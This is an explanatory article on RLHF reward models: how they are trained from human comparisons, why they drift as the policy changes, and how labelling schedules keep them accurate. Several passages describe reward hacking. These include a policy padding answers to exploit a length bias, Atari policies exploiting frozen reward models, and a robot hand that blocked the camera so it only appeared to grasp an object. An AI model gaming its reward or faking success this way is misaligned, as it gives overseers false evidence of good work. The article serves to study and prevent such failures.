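# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and keeping them accurate as the policy changes

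## How a reward model learns from human comparisons and trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, in tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good output. Developers ask people to compare some of the model's outputs, train a second network called the reward model to predict those comparisons, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The original model is the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

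The method became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Third, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the scores the reward model gave its answers. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

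The reward model is normally a separate network rather than a second output layer on the policy. OpenAI researchers tried using one network for both in 2019 but abandoned the approach. Because the two networks share no parameters, training the policy does not update the reward model, which can become less accurate as the policy's outputs change.

### Why people do not score the outputs themselves

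In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an output, the output gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Each training run needs scores for a great many outputs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used two million outputs per run and had at most 60,000 human labels. If one person spent thirty seconds on each output, scoring two million would take about eight years of full-time work. Training would also have to pause at every step while people scored the current batch of several hundred outputs. Similarly, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who reproduced OpenAI's work on summaries in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained on a million outputs with 92,858 comparisons.

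A fixed formula could score outputs fast enough, but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can state human preferences about a model's outputs precisely enough to optimise against. Researchers on summarisation had long used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that people preferred summaries from a system that optimised a learned reward model to those from one that optimised ROUGE. A reward model learns preferences from examples, so nobody has to specify them, and people label only tens of thousands of outputs while the model scores the millions that training needs.

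Developers mostly ask labellers to compare outputs rather than score them out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried scores in an earlier version of their work. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and when scores clustered around 7 and 8, careless labellers became hard to catch. Scores also drifted over a training run as labellers got used to the changing policy's outputs. Comparisons avoid much of this, because a labeller who has become stricter is stricter about both outputs.

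### Building the reward model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, that encodes the text up to that point. Its output layer converts this vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and those numbers determine how likely each token is to come next. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the hidden vector has 1,280 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

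To build a reward model, a developer copies such a network, usually after the fine-tuning on example answers, and replaces its output layer with a reward head, a linear layer that gives a single number. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden vector by a weight and adds up the results. For that GPT-2 model, the head needs 1,280 weights and perhaps a constant, while the old layer needed about 64 million weights. The head's weights start at random values, but the layers below it keep what the language model learned from ordinary text, which is why tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that training then adjusts the whole network, not just the head.

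The network could produce a number at every token, but only the number at the last token is used as the score. This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so only the last hidden vector can reflect the complete prompt and answer. Developers usually end each answer with a special end marker and take the score there. In one summary that Huang and colleagues show, the number is −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end marker, so the summary's score is 0.65. In every answer they examined, the earlier numbers are almost always negative, but these are not meaningful scores because training only corrected the last number. An answer that breaks off without an end marker has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it a fixed −1.

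The reward head is easy to confuse with the value head, which has the same shape but a different job. At every token, the value head estimates the reward that the policy can expect from that point to the end of the output. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in all the work described so far, needs this estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward head a pairwise ranking loss and the value head a loss based on the squared error between its estimate and the reward actually earned. According to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), the value head is often a second output on the policy network, beside the next-token layer. Stiennon and colleagues kept it on a separate network because its early updates could otherwise damage the policy.

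| Network | Output | Training target | Changes while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for every possible next token | High reward | Yes |
| Value network | At every token, the reward still to be expected | Rewards that the policy's outputs earned | Yes |
| Reward model | One score for a complete output | Human comparisons | No, unless someone retrains it |
| Reference model | A probability for every possible next token | None (a fixed copy of the starting policy) | No |

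OpenAI's summarisation and InstructGPT teams both started the value network as a copy of the reward model, so the two give identical scores at first. The value network then keeps learning from the policy's latest outputs, while the reward model stays fixed. However well the value network follows the policy, it can't be used to check the reward model's accuracy, because it learns to predict the reward model's scores.

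### The Bradley–Terry loss

The comparisons say which output won and never by how much. To get scores out of them, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each output has a hidden strength, and the chance that it wins is its share of the two strengths. Writing the strength of output A as exp(r(A)), where r(A) is its score, gives

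P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so each comparison contributes its own term. With a minus sign, to make it something to minimise, that term is the loss:

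loss = −log P(the output the labeller chose beats the other one).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.3 and answer B a score of 0.1. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the labeller chose B, which had a predicted chance of about 0.23, the loss is about 1.46. A model that gave both answers in every pair the same score would have a loss of about 0.69 on each pair.

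The loss also determines how strongly each comparison pushes the scores. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the output the labeller rejected. In the first case it is 0.23, which pushes A up and B down. In the second it is 0.77, which pushes B up and A down more than three times as hard. If 77 of 100 labellers choose A, the scores settle at a difference of about 1.2, where the opposing pushes balance and the average loss is lowest.

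Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probability or the loss, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Scores of 101.3 and 100.1 differ by 1.2, just as 1.3 and 0.1 do, so the probability is still 0.77 and the loss still 0.26. A score of 1.3 therefore means nothing by itself. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. Doubling the scores to 2.6 and 0.2, however, would raise the predicted probability to 0.92. Since the zero point is arbitrary, developers choose a convenient one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers their contractors wrote averaged 0.

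Labellers can give several comparisons at once by ranking more than two answers. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into the data as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfit after a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update prevented this.

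A reward model trained this way predicts human choices fairly well. In a test on the InstructGPT data, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement on this data. But these figures are for outputs similar to the training data, and the policy produces different kinds of outputs as it changes.

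### Training the policy against the score

If the score were the only goal, the policy could go anywhere that the score led. Ziegler and colleagues show what happens when a policy has to write positive text and nothing else holds it back: one continuation reads "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which makes the reward for answer y to prompt x

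R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β is the penalty per nat.

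If an answer scores 2.5 and the policy is now exp(20) times as likely as the reference model to write it, the log ratio is 20 nats. At β = 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, which leaves a reward of 1.5. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs near those the reward model was trained on.

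One training step in Huang and colleagues' setup starts with 512 prompts. The policy writes an answer to each, and the reward model scores the finished answers. The reference model computes its own probability for every token, which is used to calculate that token's KL deduction. The last token receives the score less its deduction, and every earlier token receives only its deduction (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). PPO then uses the value network's estimates to calculate an advantage for each token, roughly how much better the answer turned out after that token than the value network had predicted. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It goes over the same batch four times and removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than 20 per cent from its value when the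 policy wrote the batch. The program also adjusts the value network's estimates towards the rewards received, then draws new prompts. A run of a million answers takes about 1,950 such steps, and the reward model stays fixed throughout.

Many newer systems drop the value network. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The scores can come from a reward model, as in PPO, so GRPO by itself does not correct a reward model's errors.

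### Distribution shift

In a hypothetical case, a developer collects comparisons of answers to cooking questions. The answers run from 20 to 80 words, and the longer one wins every comparison because the shorter one leaves out steps. A reward model could fit these labels with a crude rule that divides the number of words by 25 and subtracts 1.5. An answer of 70 words then scores 1.3 and one of 40 words scores 0.1, the same scores as in the worked example. A better reward model might count the steps that an answer explains. Both models rank every labelled pair correctly, and both would pass a test on new pairs from the same collection, so the developer can't use such a test to find out which model training produced.

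Suppose the reward model learned the crude rule and scores longer answers higher. The policy's answers grow to 100 words, then 200, then 400, padded with repetition and unrequested history of the dish. The 400-word answer scores 14.5, while a complete 80-word answer scores 1.7. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability above 99.99 per cent that a person prefers the long answer, but most people would choose the short one. The KL penalty may not prevent this. If the long answer has moved 100 nats from the reference model, a β of 0.05 subtracts 5 points and leaves 9.5, which is still above the short answer's score.

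This is distribution shift, the difference between the outputs the reward model was trained on and those it now has to score. The reward model and people's preferences have not changed, but the policy now produces answers that the reward model scores differently than people would. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output, and experiments since 2020 have measured where that point lies.

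Bias towards length also occurs in practice. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that learned reward scores were strongly correlated with length, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over fine-tuned models. The bias in the labels can be much weaker than in the cooking example and still affect the policy. *RRM* (2024) reports that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60 per cent of its reward model's training pairs, yet policies trained with that reward model were wordier than those trained with a corrected version. Part of the bias may come from the labellers, who may associate length with quality without noticing it, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests.

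The mathematics of the KL penalty explains why small errors matter so much. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would maximise the penalised reward exactly. It makes each answer's probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

The best possible policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the score divided by β, which is small. If the reward model overrates one kind of answer by half a point and β is 0.05, that policy makes those answers exp(10), or about 22,000, times as probable relative to the rest as they should be. Real training stops short of that optimum but moves the policy toward it. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that average error on the reference data is the wrong measure of a reward model, because the policy concentrates on kinds of answers that those data may hardly cover.

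A shift in the policy's outputs does not necessarily make the scores unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a reward on 25,600 answers that a small policy wrote during training, using questions with an answer key, and the average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers. That reward estimated whether an answer was correct, which developers can check against the key at every stage, but human preferences have no such key. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to look for outputs with unusually high scores and weak support from other checks, and to test the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

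### When to collect the labels

The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare the new outputs. In the cooking example, if a labeller prefers the 80-word answer to the 400-word one, the crude rule has a loss of about 12.8 on that single comparison, against 0.26 on a pair it ranks correctly by the margin in the worked example. Retraining on it would therefore move the reward model strongly away from that rule. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also describes repeatedly updating the reward model as a common response to the problem. Ziegler and colleagues distinguish three schedules for collecting the comparisons.

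In offline labelling, people compare the original model's outputs once, before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward model then stays fixed. This schedule is the simplest to run, but in the cooking example, no labeller ever sees a 400-word answer.

In online labelling, people compare outputs from the current policy throughout the training run, and the developer periodically retrains the reward model. Labellers would see the first padded answers of 100 or 150 words soon after the policy began to write them. The drawback is that labelling, reward-model training and policy training all depend on one another, and there is little time to check the labellers' work.

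In batched labelling, the developer trains a reward model on one batch of comparisons, trains the policy against that fixed reward model, then collects a new batch of comparisons on the new policy's outputs and repeats. The policy's outputs may well reach 400 words in the first round, but the second batch of labels would correct the reward model before the next round. Ziegler and colleagues recommended this schedule after trying online labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues adopted it. The names are not used consistently. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure "offline", although they went back to the labellers repeatedly.

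Many projects fall between these schedules. Ouyang and colleagues write that collecting comparisons and training the policy can alternate indefinitely, with each new reward model learning from comparisons of the best current policy's outputs. But most of their comparisons came from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and a smaller part came from policies already trained against a reward model.

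## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017: asking for labels once or throughout training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train policies for seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. Ziegler and colleagues applied human comparisons to GPT-2 two years later. Christiano's team chose tasks that already had a scoring rule, so they could measure progress and check whether a policy with a high predicted reward was also performing well. They hid the score from the policy, blacking out the part of the screen that displays it. In some runs, they also used the score to label clips in place of a person.

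### Three processes running at once

The policy plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. A program cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from that play and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". A third process keeps refitting the reward model to the answers. In this arrangement, called online labelling, the three processes run without waiting for one another, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it.

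Here the reward model scores individual moments rather than complete outputs. In the Atari games it takes four consecutive frames and returns one number, and a clip's score is the sum over its 25 steps. The preference loss compares the sums for two clips. The labeller never indicates which moment made a clip better, so the reward model has to learn this from many clips.

In the runs with human labels, people gave 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Most labellers were contractors, but one researcher labelled two of the robot tasks. The contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of them, or about 0.55 per cent. The paper puts the share at under 1 per cent, while *Learning through human feedback*,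 DeepMind's own account of the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), puts it at around 0.1 per cent.

On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. Atari results varied more. With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a policy trained on the game's own score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The team also used about 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gained about 70 hours of simulated experience.

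### Design choices for a changing reward

Refitting the reward model can shift all the scores, since their zero point is arbitrary, and can also spread them out. Either would disturb the policy's training, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation (0.05 in the Atari games). They also chose reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from fresh play, because a policy that learns from stored play can end up training on rewards from an outdated reward model. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used stored play in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, but recomputed its rewards with the current reward model every time the policy trained on it.

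To allow for careless answers, the 2017 team assumed a 10 per cent chance that a labeller responds at random. The predicted probability P becomes 0.9P + 0.05, so it never falls below 0.05. If the reward model gives a clip a 0.0001 chance of winning and the labeller picks it anyway, the loss is about 3.0 instead of 9.2, so a single mistaken label has less influence on the scores. Ibarz and colleagues later measured error rates of 5 to 10 per cent among their own labellers, which suggests the allowance was about right.

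Labelling was heaviest at the start. Each Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. After T frames, the labelling rate was proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), so it fell to half its initial value by five million frames and a tenth by 45 million. The reward model needs many labels before its scores are useful, then enough new ones to stay accurate as the policy reaches new situations. To help with this, the Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones still had an effect when the total grew large. The exact schedule may not matter much. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests on simulated robots, compared falling, constant and rising rates with the same total number of labels and found no big gain from varying the rate in most tasks.

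### Asking about clips on which the networks disagree

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward was the average of their rescaled scores. The ensemble also helped choose which pairs of clips people compared. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks give the left clip chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a label will correct at least one of them, but if all three give it 0.9, a label will probably change them little.

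Choosing pairs by how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees about them has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice and slower, so they dropped the ensemble. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot over ten runs. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also found it better on a simulated running robot, most clearly when training started from 50 labelled pairs. With 25, the networks had probably learned too little for their disagreement to be informative, and 100 were enough for a good reward model without any selection. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs, and a larger one from showing more behaviour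 in each clip.

One reason for the weak results is that disagreement can be high in situations the policy no longer reaches. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the chosen clips in a simple navigation task and found that they typically lay outside the area the current policy visited. Labels on such clips may improve the reward model overall without helping the policy. Choosing only from recent play worked better, and performance fell when the researchers drew 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the whole history of play. For a reward model that has to follow a changing policy, choosing recent clips seems to matter more than choosing clips the networks disagree about.

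Christiano and colleagues suggested that choosing questions by the expected value of the information in the answer would be better. A later rule, information gain, is close to this. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which network was right. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 from two networks differ by as much as predictions of 0.99 and 0.59, but the information gain is about 0.12 bits for the first pair and 0.21 bits for the second. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested several rules on simulated control tasks, with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five.

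With language models the evidence is also divided. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, for models of up to 7 billion parameters, choosing comparisons by uncertainty brought almost no gain and made each round take about 20 times as long. It measured uncertainty from the policy's own probabilities, without an ensemble. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) used an ensemble to decide which prompts needed an outside label, and the ensemble labelled the rest. With the same number of outside labels, its models won more comparisons against the starting model than models trained by rival methods. But a reward model supplied those labels and judged the results, so the experiment did not test the method on human judgements.

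### Gathering every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program labeled the comparisons in these tests by picking the clip with the higher true score, so human error cannot explain a bad result. The robot results average five runs with 700 labels each, and the Atari results average three runs with 5,500 labels each, or 5,000 when all the labels were gathered at the beginning.

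The version with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept returning the ball in the same pattern, and the rallies could go on indefinitely. With labels throughout training, 3,300 were enough to come close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong.

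The likely cause is that the early clips showed very few won points. An untrained Pong policy moves its paddle at random and loses nearly every point, so a reward model trained on its clips can learn that losing a point is bad but has little evidence about winning one. Suppose this reward model gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, including a won point. A policy that attacks and wins a game 21–10 gets a predicted reward of −10, while one that rallies forever gets 0, the highest reward this model can give. On the true score, the attacking policy is 11 points ahead.

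Leike and colleagues add that the reward model also has to predict rewards for situations nobody has labelled, and its predictions can be too high. If it gave every step of a long rally a small positive reward, the policy would lose reward by ending the rally, even if it won the point. Online labelling can correct both errors. Once the policy starts to rally, the labellers see clips of rallies and an occasional won point, and they prefer the won point.

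The Pong result comes from very few runs, and the paper does not report how many of them ended in endless rallies. The experiment was also a severe test of offline labelling, because the labels came from a policy that could not yet play.

### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues removed that weakness. They worked on nine Atari games, first trained the policy on recordings of an expert player, and collected up to 6,800 comparisons over a run, mostly from a program with access to the true score. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Each reward model had been trained on labels for good play as well as bad, so it should have made the game easier to learn.

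The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than one trained alongside its reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. The frozen reward models matched the true score well over long stretches of play but less well from moment to moment. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the policies exploited rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, if a reward model gives its reward just before the player picks up a key, a policy could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away.

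With online training, the true score still sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the drops were temporary. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, because continued labelling can lower the predicted reward for an exploit once it becomes common. Labels on good play, which the reward model in the Pong failure lacked, were not enough to prevent reward hacking, since the frozen reward models had them and still failed in three of nine games.

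Continued labelling cannot correct the labellers' own mistakes. When people replaced the program as labellers in Pong, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, and the policy sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. Labelling continued throughout both runs. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened that behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that labellers could judge depth.

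### Differences from language models

The 2017 policies began with random movements, whereas a language model can write fluent answers before any reward training. Comparisons collected at the start of its training already cover many of the answers that people want. The Pong experiment therefore cannot show how soon a language model begins to write answers that its first labels don't cover, or how much its performance suffers when it does.

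We also cannot tell from this experiment whether a KL penalty would have prevented the damage. Christiano and colleagues had no competent starting policy to use as a reference model, and they rewarded the policy for varying its actions so that it would keep exploring.

Rewards also accumulate differently. In control tasks, rewards for single steps add up, while a language model usually gets one reward for a whole answer, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. A Pong policy can therefore collect a small error in the reward thousands of times in one rally. A language model gains from a longer answer only if the reward model scores it higher, as in the cooking example.

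Both experiments relied on a true score, which generated most of the labels and exposed the failures. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, note that reward is much less specifically defined for open-ended writing than for a control task. A language model has no game score, so people have to read its answers to find out whether they are getting worse while its predicted reward rises.

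## GPT-2, 2019: a reward head on a language model, retrained during training

Two years after the Atari experiments, Ziegler and colleagues applied online labelling to the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the policy added 24 tokens to a passage from a book, and people picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens, one task using news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other using Reddit posts. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label that users put before a summary of their own post.

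The team retrained the reward model 19 times in each online run to keep it accurate on the policy's latest outputs. Labellers almost always preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones, but the policy had copied most of its sentences from the posts.

### A choice among four outputs

The policy was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The reward model started as a copy of it, plus a linear reward head with 1,280 randomly initialized weights.

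Labellers saw one prompt with four candidate outputs and picked the best. Reading a long post takes more time than reading one more summary of it, so four candidates make better use of a labeller's time than two. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to four outputs with a longer denominator. If the labeller picks output b, the probability that the reward model gave to that choice is

P(b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y_0)) + exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2)) + exp(r(x, y_3))],

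and the loss is −log P(b), averaged over all the choices. The paper prints this loss without the minus sign, which must be a misprint, because minimising that version would push the chosen output's score down.

Suppose the four scores are 1.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.5. The first output then has a probability of about 0.58 and the last about 0.10, so the loss is 0.55 if the labeller picks the first and 2.35 if they pick the last. In the second case, training pushes the last score up with a strength of about 0.9 and pushes the other three down in proportion to their probabilities, so the first score falls most. Picking one output from four shows which output is better in only three of the six possible pairs, because it doesn't rank the rejected outputs against each other.

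After training the reward model, the team shifted and rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on outputs from the original GPT-2. The shift is only a convenience, but the scale affects how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy. If a retrained reward model spread its scores twice as widely, the same β would restrain the policy half as much, and the policy would move further from the original model for a reason unrelated to the labels. The team used a β of 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. For the two style tasks, it instead set a target distance from the original model of 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. The program raised β by up to 2 per cent per update when the policy was beyond the target distance, and lowered it when the policy was closer.

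### Nineteen retrainings

A run trained the policy on two million outputs. The team set the number of labels it needed before output number n with the formula

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²],

where N₀ is the number of labels collected before the run and N is the final total. Halfway through, (1 − 0.5)² is 0.25, so three quarters of the later labels are due. The last quarter of the run needs only about 6 per cent of them. If a project began with 10,000 labels and planned for 60,000, it would need 47,500 by the halfway point. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind this schedule, and the program kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them so that this would happen less often.

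The team trained the reward model once before the run and 19 more times during it, each time after the same number of new labels. Labels were collected faster early on, so about three quarters of the retrainings came in the first half of the run. Each time, the team put a new, randomly initialized head on the original GPT-2 and trained this model for one pass over all the labels collected so far. If the team had kept training one network on all the labels so far, the network would have been trained on the earliest labels 20 times and probably overfitted them.

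Christiano and colleagues had trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. Ziegler's team kept every label, so at most about a twentieth of the labels were new at the last retraining. Old and new labels can be mixed because they are comparisons. The team's earlier version used 1-to-10 ratings, which drifted, so a 7 from late in a run would not have meant the same as a 7 from the start.

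Most questions offered four outputs from the same policy, but some offered two from the current policy and two from the original GPT-2. The team used the answers to these mixed questions to estimate how often people preferred the current policy's outputs, then added the answers to the training data.

In a test with a smaller GPT-2, a program replaced the labellers. It always chose the continuation that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews rated more positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy scored nearly as high with the classifier as a policy trained directly on its ratings. The procedure could therefore recover a known preference from a realistic number of labels, at least when the labeller made no mistakes.

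### Why the reward model and policy stayed separate

Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to use one network with two heads, one for the policy and one for the reward. It would need only one forward pass for each output, and training it to write might also improve the reward predictions. They thought joint training might keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it.

Several attempts to train one network to both write and judge failed, because there were at most 60,000 labels for judging and two million policy outputs for writing. In one pass through both, the network would train on about 33 outputs for every label. To balance the two, the team would have had to repeat each label about 33 times, and it already limited the separate reward model to a single pass to avoid overfitting.

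The policy and the reward model are still usually separate networks, although according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) they often start from the same parameters and train on the same data. Researchers have since found several ways for the two to share more.

One option is to share a network only while the reward model learns. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, trained a network with a language-model head and a reward head on the same set of comparisons. The language-model head learned to imitate the preferred answer, and the reward head learned to score it higher, so neither task had far more data than the other. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter network wrote about as well as one trained only to imitate, with average win rates of 48.5 and 48.6 per cent. The 1.3-billion-parameter network did worse than its imitation-only counterpart,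 at 43.5 per cent against 49.1, perhaps because it had too little capacity for both tasks.

For reinforcement learning, the Microsoft team froze this network and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Turning off the adapters gives back the reference model and the reward model, so memory holds one large network instead of four. The policy and the value network each need their own adapter. When they shared one, the average win rate fell from 55.5 to 46.5 per cent. The reward model still stays fixed as the policy changes.

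### The language-model head as a regulariser

A reward model can also keep its language-model head without serving as the policy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one network to write solutions to school maths problems and another, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They kept the networks separate so they could stop training the first after two passes over the training data, before its solutions became too alike. The verifier did better when it also kept learning to predict the next token, presumably because learning to predict the text of solutions helps it distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones.

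Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, applied a similar idea to human preferences. Their concern was the random reward head. Early in training, its errors can distort what the layers below learned from ordinary text, and the reward model then does worse on unfamiliar outputs. They kept the old head beside the new one and trained both with

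loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss.

The simplest version of the text loss, which also proved the most reliable, falls as the language-model head gives the preferred answer a higher probability. It acts as a regulariser, an extra term that discourages a network from fitting its training data in ways that fail on other data. Yang and colleagues derived it by imagining a reward model trained against a policy optimised to get undeserved high scores. They then loosened the mathematical link between that policy and the reward model, so the derivation only motivates the method, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

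The table shows how often reward models with 2 billion parameters picked the preferred answer. HHH-Alignment is a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differ from the training data.

| Reward model | Familiar data, 400,000 training pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | Familiar data, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head trained | 63.8% | 66.4% | 63.9% | 68.6% |
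| Ordinary reward model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| With language-model head | 73.2% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 78.7% |

With 400,000 pairs, the added head improved accuracy by about one point on familiar data and more than six points on HHH-Alignment. The gain on unfamiliar data was larger with 40,000 pairs, which is closer to what Ziegler's team had. Freezing the layers and training only the head gave the worst results, so the layers need to change, but only within limits.

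The regularised reward model was also more reliable when a policy optimised against it. In this test, a larger, fixed reward model replaced people in labelling 20,000 training pairs and judging the outputs. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's true score, as judged by the larger model, began to fall early in PPO training while the predicted reward rose, whereas both rose with the regularised one. But the labels were simulated, the reward models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the PPO runs used 20,000 training samples, a hundredth of the number of outputs in Ziegler's runs. Regularisation seems to let a reward model go longer without new labels, though this experiment cannot show how much longer in a full-length run.

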